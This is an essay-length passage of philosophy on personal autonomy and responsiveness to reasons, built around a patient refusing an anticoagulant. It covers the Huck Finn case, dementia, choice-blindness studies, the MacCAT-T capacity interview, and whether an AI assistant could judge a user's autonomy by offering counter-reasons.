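In the middle case, Mara resembles Fred, who would leave his house only for a fire. It would be strange to say that he governed himself when he stayed at home. Weimer's verdict is therefore better for autonomy, whatever one decides about blame. The resulting standard is not too strict, since someone who could have acted on her judgement but didn't still meets it. The ability to act on one's judgement can also include help from others. Weimer treats Beth's access to treatment as part of her ability to give up heroin, so Mara's ability can include her daughter's company at breakfast.

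Mara does not have to stop dreading the tablet. Weimer distinguishes control over having an attitude from control over how it influences behaviour, and holds that autonomy includes both. If she can swallow the tablet despite her dread, she controls how the dread influences her behaviour, even though she does not control whether she feels it.

### Which reasons a person must be able to recognise

Whether evidence calls for a review depends on some standard of what matters. Weimer insists that there is a fact about whether evidence calls for a review, but he does not say what the standard is. It could come from morality, the person's own good or her own aims.

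Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires receptivity to some moral reasons. If Fischer is also right that autonomy requires moral responsibility, a man who could not see why other people's pain mattered could not make an autonomous decision about treatment for his own heart. That is hard to believe, because he might weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed as carefully as anyone. Autonomy may require responsibility in Knutzen's broader sense, which covers how well a person runs her own life, but it does not seem to require moral responsibility for every choice.

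Weimer's own objection to using Wolf's theory suggests judging autonomy by the person's own aims. Wolf requires an ability to respond to the right reasons, but people also direct themselves towards bad ends, whether or not they pay attention to the evidence. A standard based on aims can still be demanding. In another of Mele's cases, CIA agents convince a devoted father that they will destroy his children's lives unless he gives up his parental values, and will make sure the children flourish if he does. Those values themselves give him a reason to give them up, and if he can't see that reason, the values have begun to control him.

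Barbara is a harder case for a standard based only on aims. If she cares about her children, their neglect is a reason, given her own aims, to reconsider the experiment. If she does not care about them at all, it may not be such a reason, and ignoring it could count as a fault only under a standard that extends beyond her aims.

Knutzen adopts such a standard. He includes moral and prudential reasons, perhaps aesthetic ones, and also reasons for belief, because people choose in light of what they believe. His claim about prudence is less controversial than it may sound, since it does not depend on any one theory of what is good for people. Even those who think a person's good consists in getting what she wants usually mean what she would want if well informed, which can differ from what she wants now.

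The range of reasons a person must be able to respond to should probably depend on the choice. To refuse treatment autonomously, Mara must be able to respond to evidence about her heart and see how her options affect her health and the things she cares about. Moral reasons matter more when a choice affects other people, as Barbara's does. Requiring the same range for every choice would either disqualify the amoral patient or excuse too much in Barbara.

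### Choosing when reasons run out

Even when a person recognises every relevant reason, those reasons may not settle what to do. Knutzen sees here another difference between moral responsibility and personal autonomy. Moral responsibility seems to require only that people can follow norms that already apply to them, but an autonomous life also seems to involve some improvisation. He therefore distinguishes rational control, which is responsiveness to reasons, from elective control, which is the freedom to choose among the options that reasons leave open.

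Some philosophers explain this freedom by claiming that people can create new reasons through an act of will. Knutzen needs only the more modest claim that reason often permits several options. The reasons may favour one option overwhelmingly, favour it slightly, or favour none because the options are evenly balanced or impossible to rank. In the last case a person may simply choose, but she still needs rational control to recognise that no option is favoured. Knutzen concedes that this explanation is not open to anyone who thinks that there is only one kind of value and that reason always demands as much of it as possible, since options would then rarely tie.

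Mara's choice in version A may be partly of this kind, since there may be no fact precise enough to settle whether a major bleed is slightly more or slightly less than twice as bad for her as a stroke. But this latitude has limits. If the drug prevented 250 strokes instead of 25 and still caused 12 bleeds, refusing it would make sense only if a bleed were more than twenty times as bad as a stroke, which few people could defend.

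Knutzen's requirement that people recognise when reasons do not settle a choice should not be too strict. Mara can govern herself even if she is convinced that refusing is the only sensible choice, as long as she could come to see how another patient might reasonably weigh the same figures differently. Her cardiologist can make the corresponding mistake by treating a preference between risking a stroke and risking a bleed as a medical finding.

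## Whether these accounts demand too much reasoning

In version A, Mara compares strokes with bleeds and can say how she weighs them. Few people make decisions that way. Suppose instead that she listens to her cardiologist, has a strong feeling against the drug, and refuses. When the cardiologist asks why, she can say only that it isn't for her. The decision still seems to be hers, and it would be odd if she lost her claim to make it because she explains herself badly.

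Cases like this lie behind the over-intellectualization objection:

1. People make many autonomous choices from habit, feeling or skill, without weighing reasons and often without being able to state any.
2. If autonomy requires responsiveness to reasons, these choices are not autonomous.
3. So autonomy does not require responsiveness to reasons.

The objection also applies to whole groups of people. Someone with little education, or in the early stages of dementia, may reason poorly about most things, and a theory that denied her autonomy would leave her open to much interference.

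The first premise is hard to dispute. Whether the second is true depends on what responsiveness involves. It might require conscious deliberation, the ability to state one's reasons, or only sensitivity to reasons, meaning that the person would choose differently if the reasons were different enough. The inarticulate Mara does not deliberate and cannot state her reasons, but she may still be sensitive to them. Perhaps she would have had no such feeling about a drug that caused no bleeding.

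### Skill, habit and deliberation

Autonomy cannot require deliberation before every choice. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required deliberating first, a person would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make this argument in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012) and conclude that people must be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating.

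Peter Railton's "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (2009) explains how people can respond to reasons without deliberating. Someone with a fluent skill, such as driving or conversation, keeps adjusting to what is happening and has good reasons for the adjustments, but would do worse if she stopped to consider each one. An experienced nurse may go back to a patient's bed because something looks wrong, before she can say what it is. Deliberation also relies on such skills, since a person needs a sense of which considerations are worth thinking about and when to stop.

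Habit is less obviously intelligent than skill. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) treats it as an important exception to the idea that practical freedom is a capacity to act on one's view of what would be best. Suppose Mara takes her blood pressure tablet every morning without thinking. She is still in control of what she does if she would stop on hearing that the manufacturer had recalled the tablets, but not if habit would make her keep taking them anyway.

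The main competence accounts can accept all this. Wolf's rescuer jumps into the water without stopping to deliberate, and Knutzen describes practical reason as a sensitivity to reasons that is "only sometimes reflective". The objection applies more strongly to some formal accounts, such as Gerald Dworkin's, which defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept or change them. It applies even more strongly to Arneson's condition, which requires people to have chosen a plan of life, because many people who run their own lives have never done so.

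### Huckleberry Finn

Requiring a person to be able to state her reasons is more tempting, because someone who can say nothing in favour of her choice may seem not to control it. The best-known counterexample comes from Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn*, and Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) brought it into the philosophical debate. Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slavery is right, and his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He sets off to do so and meets two slave hunters, but he can't get the words out. Instead he tells them that the man on the raft is white and scares them off with a lie about smallpox. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

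Bennett thought that Huck's sympathy had defeated a bad morality, but Arpaly gives Huck more credit. According to Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Arpaly thinks Huck cannot betray Jim because he has seen many signs on the journey that Jim is a person just like himself, though Huck has never deliberated about them. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly uses "Huck Finn case" for any case in which someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right while believing it to be wrong. Such cases can be ordinary. For example, Ted believes that drinking is immoral, but he buys his friend Clarissa a drink because she is in a crisis and it will help her to talk.

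On this reading, Huck responds to an excellent reason that he could not state and would deny having. Arpaly concludes that his act has moral worth, which is not the same as autonomy. But the example also bears on autonomy, because Huck has the ability Wolf requires, to do the right thing for the right reasons. He fails Fischer's condition because he acts against his own values, but this seems to be evidence against the condition rather than against Huck's autonomy.

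In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck is acting against a settled judgement. When Twain gave public readings of the episode in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck is torn between his conscience and a motive that he already half recognises as moral. Holton thinks that few people, if any, respond to moral reasons without being aware of it, partly because people like to think well of themselves and so notice their creditable motives. But he accepts that people can use a skill without being aware of what they are doing. To turn right, for example, a cyclist first steers briefly to the left, and most cyclists do this reliably without knowing it.

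Holton may be right about Huck, but Huck could not have explained a half-recognised motive to the slave hunters or to himself. The example therefore still counts against requiring people to state their reasons, though it counts less clearly against requiring some awareness of them.

Clarke raises a different difficulty. Later in the novel, Huck helps Tom Sawyer torment Jim, who is now a captive, and he shows little concern for any other enslaved person. Perhaps Huck had sensed on the river only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually received. Clarke argues that this would explain the lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's reading does. When people cannot say what moves them, it is hard for others to tell which reason they are responding to. But we can make progress by looking, as Clarke does, at how Huck behaves when the circumstances change. Fischer and Ravizza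 similarly look for a pattern across possible situations, and a person's actions can reveal such a pattern even if she never describes it.

### Tracking reasons and responding to them as reasons

Another of Arpaly's examples is closer to personal autonomy. Emily believes she ought to take a doctorate in chemistry. She starts one, becomes restless and unhappy, and leaves because of these feelings, though she thinks leaving is irrational. In fact the programme does not suit her, and her feelings are a response to signs of this that she has never put together. In a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) discusses, Arpaly argues that a person is sometimes more rational in acting against her best judgement than in following it.

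Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, also holds that emotions can alert people to important reasons that they cannot articulate, even when they have judged that there are no such reasons. She distinguishes tracking reasons from responding to them as reasons. An animal that flees from a predator tracks a reason, because its behaviour changes with the danger, but it has no concept of a reason and cannot ask, as people can, whether its fear is justified. On her view, people need to keep up habits of monitoring themselves, so that they learn when to trust their feelings and when to be suspicious of them, but they need not consult their judgement before each act.

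Her distinction improves the account of version C. The conflict between Mara's dread and her judgement does not by itself show which is more sensitive to reasons. If the dread would lift when the cardiologist offered a drug with no risk of bleeding, it may be a response to the 12 bleeds, and Mara may have given them too little weight in reaching her judgement. But if it would remain whatever the drug did, it is not a response to anything relevant.

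Tracking alone is not enough for autonomy, however. If a person's feelings happened to follow the facts but she could never question those feelings, she would be unable to correct them once they began to mislead her. She needs some ability to treat a consideration as a reason, which might seem to bring back all the intellectual demands that Huck and Emily fail to meet. Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* explores the idea that someone can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one. Silverstein finds this promising but thinks it requires a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what it is to be a reason in other terms. A less ambitious solution is to require only the capacity for self-correction. Emily need not have examined her unhappiness before she left, provided she could have noticed if it had come from a bad month rather than from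 the programme.

### People with dementia who still value things

Even requiring a capacity for self-correction may demand too much of some people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that respect for a person's autonomy requires carers to follow the wishes she expressed before she developed dementia. He thought that a patient with serious dementia has lost the capacity for autonomy, which involves shaping one's life by a coherent sense of one's own character. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, replies that many patients can still value things, and that this ability is the core of the capacity for autonomy.

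Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. A person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on living up to it. She does not have to remember her past or have a view of her life as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who took part in a psychologist's research. He was proud of contributing to science and dismissed the group activities at his day centre as filler. He could not have organised a research project or perhaps even a bus journey, but he knew what mattered to him. Jaworska thinks other people can do the planning in such cases, and that helping a patient act on his values is a way of respecting his autonomy.

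This is a good objection to accounts that require a person to work everything out alone. Suppose Mara had moderate dementia and could not follow the leaflet, but still cared deeply about living in her own home. Her daughter could tell her that a stroke would make her much less likely to stay there, and Mara might change her mind about the drug. She would be responding to a reason, although her daughter had made the connection for her.

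Jaworska's patients are also a weaker counterexample to the competence view than they first appear, because someone who thinks it would be a mistake to stop valuing something already has a rudimentary idea of getting things right. But this capacity may be very limited. If Mara forgot her daughter's explanation within minutes, she could not keep her decision under review as Weimer requires, and she might refuse the drug again the next morning. It would be wrong to lower the standard until she passed, because it would then protect refusals that depended only on which facts she happened to remember that day.

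Knutzen deals with such patients by separating autonomy from other grounds for respect. His notion of valuing is stricter than Jaworska's because it includes the belief that certain considerations are reasons, and he denies that people below the threshold have autonomy's strong protection against paternalism. But he thinks that anyone with a perspective of her own deserves a kind of respect for it. Hirsch's *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* goes further and finds "pre-forms" of autonomy in some people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease. These pre-forms express what matters to these people, and Hirsch argues that they are worth protecting and promoting even without reflection. The practical difference is small if both views require carers to find out what a patient values and give it weight. Knutzen's wording is clearer, because it does not imply that Dr B's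 preferences had the same authority over his medical treatment as a competent patient's would.

### Experiments on the reasons people give

The cases so far involve people who cannot state their reasons, but psychologists have also studied people who readily state their reasons and get them wrong. In a study from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair furthest to the right, and 12 per cent chose the pair furthest to the left. Shoppers explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship, and nobody mentioned position.

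In a 2005 experiment on what they call choice blindness, published in *Science*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in 13 per cent of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. In the undetected trials, participants defended choices they had not made, with about as much detail and confidence as in the ordinary trials. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman originally chosen wore none.

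The effect extends to moral opinions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported giving 160 people a survey and secretly reversing two of the statements after the participants had rated them. When the participants reviewed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued for the opposite of a view they had just expressed.

These results are serious evidence against relying on what people say about their reasons, but weaker evidence that people do not respond to reasons. The participants chose a face before the switch, so the switch cannot show what led to that choice. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no reason to prefer one pair, and position may have broken the tie. The stocking experiment would be more troubling if shoppers had passed over a much better pair on the left.

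People's access to their own choices also varies with how someone asks about them. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants recall, step by step, how they had made the choice. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. So at least some people who confabulate have an ability that they do not use when they answer quickly.

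Jonathan Haidt's experiments on moral dumbfounding raise a different worry, that people keep a judgement after losing every reason for it. In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories. In the most famous one, two adult siblings have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Only 20 per cent of the students thought this was acceptable. The others tended to cite dangers that the story had excluded, and when the interviewer pointed this out, many dropped the reason but kept the verdict. Haidt took this as evidence that intuition produces most moral judgements and that reasoning mainly defends them afterwards.

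That looks uncomfortably like Mara's refusal in version B. But the students may not have believed the story. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found in 2015 that many participants doubted that the siblings would escape harm. After setting aside those participants, and those who appealed to a moral norm against incest, they found almost nobody in a sample of 53 who was truly dumbfounded. Railton makes a related point with a story about siblings who play Russian roulette and come to no harm. Most people would call the game wrong, and they would not be irrational to keep saying so after learning that nobody got hurt, because the risk was a reason against playing.

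In a 2017 study, Cillian McHugh and colleagues interviewed 31 people, most of whom at some point admitted that they had no reason for a judgement or simply repeated that the act was wrong. McHugh's group later found that some people who endorse a principle when a researcher offers it do not apply it consistently. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than Haidt suggested, and it is hard to distinguish from reasonable doubt about an artificial story.

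Even if a student truly had no reason left, that would not show that feelings in general are insensitive to reasons. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, criticises Haidt for treating emotions as automatic reactions over which people have little reflective control. That assumption already makes any judgement that comes from feeling insensitive to reasons, and Emily's case suggests that the assumption is false.

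### Borg's defence of acting for reasons

A sceptic could reply that the experiments form a pattern in which people misreport their reasons and are influenced by factors they never notice. *Why Did You Really Do It?* (Gascón 2021) describes research on the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help someone in distress less often when others are present. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept denying it. Here the unnoticed factor does more than settle a choice between equally good options.

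Emma Borg answers this sort of scepticism in her book *Acting for Reasons* (2024). She told Mölder (2025), in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, that adults typically act for the reasons they have, though not always, and not always properly. Much of the case against this view concerns heuristics, the mental short cuts people use to decide quickly. Borg thinks the sceptics confuse two ideas of a heuristic. On the first, it is a habit that makes no use of reasons, so people who rely on it are not responding to reasons. On the second, it is a rule of thumb for deciding on limited evidence. Someone who follows such a rule still consults some of the evidence, and this can be rational when a good enough answer will do.

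Even the bystander effect may partly fit this description, since Gascón notes that the presence of others can make it reasonable to expect that someone else will help. Many patients likewise accept a treatment because their doctor recommends it. They consult very little evidence, but they would usually hesitate if they learned that a drug company was paying the doctor. A patient who would not hesitate is using the same short cut without being responsive to reasons. So even with Borg's distinction, we still have to ask of each heuristic whether the person would drop it if there were signs that it had stopped working.

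Borg also appeals to the success of everyday psychology, with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone agrees by telephone to give a lecture and says which flight she will be on, and days later her host meets her at the airport. He can predict her arrival because he assumes that she acts on her beliefs and intentions. This is good evidence that people act for reasons as they see them, but not that they can recognise the reasons there are. Mara in version B is just as predictable, since anyone who knows that she thinks the tracing is a fake can foresee that she will refuse the drug.

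Only cases where good and bad reasons have different effects can show that people respond to good reasons. Gascón cites experiments by Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier in which people who heard or exchanged arguments became more likely to solve logical problems. The design ruled out that they were merely following whoever seemed most confident. Change can also be slow, so a short experiment can miss it. Gascón mentions Jens Kjeldsen's interviews with people who had taken between four and nine years to change their minds on important social or political issues.

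### What the accounts must give up

The objection is a reason to stop requiring deliberation and explanation, but not sensitivity to reasons. Wolf's Reason View and Knutzen's account need little revision, because both require an ability that a person can exercise through skill or feeling. Fischer and Ravizza need to be more careful about the interviewer who looks for a pattern in a person's answers, because the pattern that matters is in how she would choose. Her answers can be evidence of what she would recognise, but an articulate person may give answers that have little to do with how she chooses, and someone like Huck may act better than his answers suggest.

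The evidence-based accounts have to change more. Niker and colleagues' four steps of reflection describe only one way of learning from experience. Pat could also soften towards unmarried parents over years of Sunday lunches with his grandchildren, without going through these steps. If his attitude changed because the children were flourishing, he would be responsive to the evidence. Weimer's demand for a rational review is reasonable if it allows for changes like this and lets other people help someone see what the evidence means.

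Defenders of these accounts must also give up a convenient test of autonomy, which is asking people to explain their choices. If people can respond to reasons they cannot state, then how well someone explains a choice to a doctor or an AI assistant is only weak evidence of whether she is responsive to reasons. The inarticulate Mara has said only that the drug isn't for her. Her cardiologist would learn more by telling her about a drug with a lower risk of bleeding and seeing whether she still felt the same.

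## Offering reasons as a test of autonomy

Telling Mara about a drug with a lower risk of bleeding, to see whether her feeling changes, is a small experiment that could become a general test. A user announces a choice, an AI assistant gives her a reason against it, and the assistant judges from her response whether the choice is autonomous. When Mara asks for help planning without the anticoagulant, the assistant might cite the 25 strokes the drug prevents and the 12 bleeds it causes. If she takes this in and thinks again, the assistant treats the refusal as her own, but if nothing makes any difference to her, it treats the refusal as something that has happened to her.

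The proposal is attractive because autonomy, on the accounts discussed so far, depends on whether reasons can affect what a person does. The obvious way to find out is to give the person a reason and see whether it changes what they do. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer does something similar, but only in imagination, where he can ask any number of questions without exhausting anyone's patience.

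### Conversation and answerability

One source of the proposal is Pettit and Smith's "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996), which describes what they call the conversational stance. When two people seriously discuss whether something is true, each assumes that there are norms about what to believe and that the other can recognise and follow them. If they disagree, they look for a mistake or a difference in their evidence, and they expect whoever was wrong to change her mind. Pettit and Smith think that people discuss what to want and do in much the same way, and the resulting ideal is orthonomy, or right rule.

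If conversation presupposes a capacity to respond to reasons, an unproductive conversation is some evidence that the capacity is missing. But Pettit and Smith's speakers assume from the start that they both have the capacity and give up that assumption only as a last resort, whereas the assistant's user has to show that she has it. Each of their speakers may also have to change their mind. If the assistant would never revise its view of the drug in light of what Mara told it, it would be examining her rather than conversing with her.

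Andrea Westlund offers a closer model, on which autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves "answerable to external, critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide them. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, explains that Westlund wants to distinguish people who govern their own practical reasoning from people who are merely in its grip. Someone who tells a friend, "That's the depression talking, not you," is describing the second condition, in which a person is cut off from considerations that count against their outlook.

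Westlund illustrates the difference with two wives. A friend asks the Deferential Wife why she has agreed to move for her husband's job when the move will disrupt her life. She struggles to answer, and finally says she just wants him to have what he wants. The Anti-Feminist defers to her husband just as much, but she can defend doing so, perhaps by citing the creed of a religious community whose way of life she values, and she is willing to keep arguing. Westlund counts only the Anti-Feminist as autonomous. Lee is less sure that the two differ so much. If the Anti-Feminist's final reason is that the Bible tells her to defer, she may be as deferential as the other wife and merely better at citing reasons.

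Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, denies that answerability is a matter of skill in argument. A deeply deferential person may be capable of examining objections, but she does not feel that she owes anyone an answer, because she hears every challenge as addressed through her to someone else. An answerable person does not have to win the argument, but she needs some humility, in the sense of being open to finding that she cannot defend her commitment. Westlund adds that people can be answerable even if nobody ever challenges them, because what matters is how they would respond. The account therefore seems to offer a test, since a challenge could reveal a disposition the person already had.

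But such a test would not measure responsiveness to reasons. Knutzen classes Westlund's account as formal, because a person can be prepared to answer for herself without being able to recognise genuine reasons. If Mara in version B is certain that the tracing is a fake, Westlund can say that she is in the grip of her belief, since Westlund thinks too much confidence can undermine answerability as well as too little. But if Mara listens patiently, admits she might be wrong, and still finds a flaw in every new piece of evidence, she seems answerable even though the state of her heart still cannot affect what she does. *Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's theory, makes a different objection, that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy, which constraining circumstances can also undermine.

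### Four things a reply can show

A person's reply to a counter-reason can be evidence that she understands the reason, that she is willing to engage with it, that she has revised a belief because of it, or that she will change what she does. The table gives the likely results if the assistant tells Mara about the 25 strokes and the 12 bleeds.

| Version | Understands | Engages | Revises a belief | Changes conduct |
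|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she prefers the stroke risk | Yes | Yes, she explains how she weighs the figures | No, she accepted them already | No |
| B: she thinks the tracing is a fake | Yes | Yes, she argues that they do not apply to her | No | No |
| C: dread stops her | Yes | Yes, she agrees that she should take the drug | No, she accepted them already | No |
| D: she distrusts the assistant | Yes, as general facts | Not about her own case | No | No |

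An assistant that checked only whether Mara changed her belief or conduct would get the same result in every version, although version A is a clear case of autonomy and version B is not. In versions A and C, Mara has no belief to revise. Under Weimer's condition, a failure to revise would count against her only if the reason were new to her and warranted reconsideration.

A change of conduct is just as ambiguous. Mara might agree to take the drug because the figures persuaded her, because she was tired of the subject, or because she does whatever she is told by anyone who sounds confident. The wife in Benson's version of *Gaslight* would look very responsive to reasons, because she would probably give up any plan as soon as her husband offered a reason against it.

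### The clinical interview

Doctors have a similar problem when they assess decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical standard that a patient must meet for her decision to bind other people. Probably the most widely used aid is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997) introduced it in *The MacCAT-T*. The interviewer tells the patient about her condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, then asks questions that test four abilities. According to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, the interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, and each answer earns 0 to 2 points.

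- Understanding (0 to 6 points) is the ability to grasp the condition and the treatment, with its benefits and risks.
- Appreciation (0 to 4 points) is the ability to see that the information applies to oneself and that the treatment might help.
- Reasoning (0 to 8 points) covers comparing the options, foreseeing their effects on daily life, and making a choice that follows from one's own explanation.
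- Expressing a choice (0 to 2 points) means stating a clear preference.

The interview covers only one treatment decision. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual gives no total score or threshold for competence. The interviewer still has to judge whether the patient has capacity.

None of the four scores depends on whether the patient agrees to the treatment or changes her mind, which makes the interview much better than the assistant's test. Mara in version A should do well on all four. In version B she can repeat what the doctor told her, and her refusal follows from her own explanation, but she loses points on appreciation because she denies that the information applies to her. The interview does less well with version C, because questions about a choice can miss a failure to carry it out. Mara may say she chooses the drug, give excellent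 reasons and then leave the tablets in the cupboard. The inarticulate Mara would lose points on reasoning, the scale with the widest range.

In the original study, 40 people recently hospitalised with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched people without mental illness took the interview. The patients did worse on average in understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for assessing the individual.

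People who score the same interview agree closely. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* reports that in the 1997 study, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 members of the comparison group, with intraclass correlations between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists rated 39 inpatients, with correlations between 0.96 and 1. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, psychiatrists who jointly interviewed secure-hospital patients had a kappa above 0.946. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

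These figures provide little evidence about whether another interview would give the same result. Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients* by having two interviewers separately see 55 newly admitted patients in London, one to seven days apart. In 91 per cent of cases, the interviewers agreed on whether the patient had capacity, with a kappa of 0.82. They agreed less on the separate abilities.

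| Ability | Agreement in 1997 (intraclass correlation) | Agreement across two interviews in 2005 (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Appreciation | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Expressing a choice | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The contrast between the two columns suggests that a score depends a good deal on the particular conversation, although the columns use different statistics and some patients may really have changed during the week. The overall judgements were steadier, probably because each interviewer also conducted an ordinary clinical interview and could consider the patient's circumstances.

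An assistant that knows Mara only from one conversation has less information. Cairns and colleagues also asked four senior clinicians to judge capacity from typed transcripts. The mean kappa was 0.60 when they had only the transcripts, and 0.84 for a second set that came with a summary of about 200 words on each patient's history and risks. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the background information probably helped. It could show, for example, that a remark that sounds paranoid refers to something that really happened.

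High agreement does not prove that raters are measuring the right thing. Cairns and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for checking judgements of capacity, so all the raters could share a mistake. They suspected that raters in their own study shared a bias towards finding capacity in patients who made the apparently correct decision to accept treatment.

### Silence and fluency

Someone who gives no answer may still have taken the reason seriously. Lee discusses a patient, called Betty by the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg, who refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life. Betty had chosen to live much of her life in solitude, and she seemed to find the demand for reasons itself unreasonable. Westlund concluded that Betty was in the grip of a commitment to independence and to opposing authority, rather than governing herself. Schellenberg worried that socially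 vulnerable people may be especially likely to find a dialogue about their reasons threatening.

Westlund replied that answerability does not require giving reasons on demand. A person can reflect in private, signal that she will think about what someone has said, or end a relationship in which the challenge arose. Only legitimate challenges call for a response. The critic must have a reason to care and be able to expect that reason to matter to the person challenged, and the challenge must invite and tolerate the kinds of response that suit the context. These conditions are sensible, but they weaken the case against Betty. If private reflection is enough, her refusal to debate with her doctors is poor evidence that she never reflected.

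The conditions also limit what an assistant may expect of Mara. Her cardiologist is responsible for her care, and her daughter might have to look after her if she had a stroke, so both have an obvious reason to ask about her decision. The assistant has no such relationship with her, and she came to it for help with something else. It can fairly mention the figures, because planning without them would be careless, but Mara does not owe it a debate. If she types "no thanks", she may want privacy, be too tired to argue, or distrust the assistant. In version D we know the reason is distrust, but we don't know whether she would dismiss the same information from her cardiologist.

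Fluent speakers may pass the test without having the capacity. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can readily defend a choice they never made, and Mara in version B could defend hers for an hour. Lee adds that skill in giving reasons can hide the effects of an oppressive upbringing. But people who have the capacity may fail because of how the tester asks. Cairns and colleagues could not tell whether one patient's odd phrasing came from illness or from speaking English as a second language. Other patients found the spoken information so demanding that the interview may have tested their memory. Earlier studies had found that an information sheet significantly improved some people's capacity.

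Lee concludes that others should still ask people about their reasons before deciding whether they are autonomous, but that anyone who denies their autonomy carries a heavy burden of proof. This seems right, and it means that a thoughtful answer can be strong evidence that Mara is responsive to reasons, while a poor answer or none is much weaker evidence that she isn't.

### An invented example: users who stay unmoved

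How strongly staying unmoved by a good reason suggests incapacity depends on how often competent people also stay unmoved. As a made-up example, suppose an assistant gives each of 1,000 users one good reason to reconsider. Fifty of them (5 per cent) lack the capacity to respond to reasons of this kind, and 45 of those 50 (90 per cent) stay unmoved.

If 60 per cent of the 950 competent users also stay unmoved, they add another 570 people, and 45 of the 615 unmoved users lack the capacity. Staying unmoved therefore raises the probability of incapacity only from 5 to about 7 per cent. If just 10 per cent of the competent users stay unmoved, they add 95 people, and 45 of the 140 unmoved users, or about 32 per cent, lack the capacity. Staying unmoved is then much more informative, but an assistant that treated every unmoved user as incompetent would still be wrong about two thirds of them.

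Before the test, the odds that a user lacks the capacity are 1 to 19. If the user stays unmoved, Bayes' theorem updates these odds by multiplying them by the rate at which incompetent users stay unmoved, divided by the rate for competent users. That ratio is 1.5 (90/60) in one case and 9 (90/10) in the other.

How often competent users reconsider depends largely on which reason the assistant offers. In version A, most competent people in Mara's position would not reconsider on hearing the same figures again, but most would on hearing news of a minor stroke. The test is therefore informative only when nearly every competent person in the user's position would respond to the reason offered. Such reasons are scarce when sensible people disagree, which is when a test would be most useful.

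The rate also depends on what counts as being moved. Many competent people will fail if the user has to change her decision, but far fewer will if she only has to acknowledge that the reason applies to her. By that second standard, Mara will pass in version A but not in version B. This is why the MacCAT-T's questions about appreciation are useful.

Offering more reasons may not help much. Suppose the assistant offers three, and each user responds to each one independently. If competent users resist each reason 60 per cent of the time, the probability that someone who resists all three lacks the capacity is about 15 per cent. If competent users resist each reason only 10 per cent of the time, that probability is about 97 per cent. But the responses are unlikely to be independent. A competent user who distrusts the assistant will probably ignore all three reasons, and if the same people resist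 every time, the second and third attempts add no information. It would be more useful to see how the user responds on another day, or to another person.

### An invented example: sound and unsound reasons

So far the assistant has offered only good reasons, which makes it impossible to tell a responsive person from a compliant one. In another invented example, Nina and Victor each hear 20 sound and 20 unsound reasons for changing a decision, in mixed order.

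| User | Sound reasons accepted | Unsound reasons accepted | Correct judgements out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 21 |
| Victor | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27 |

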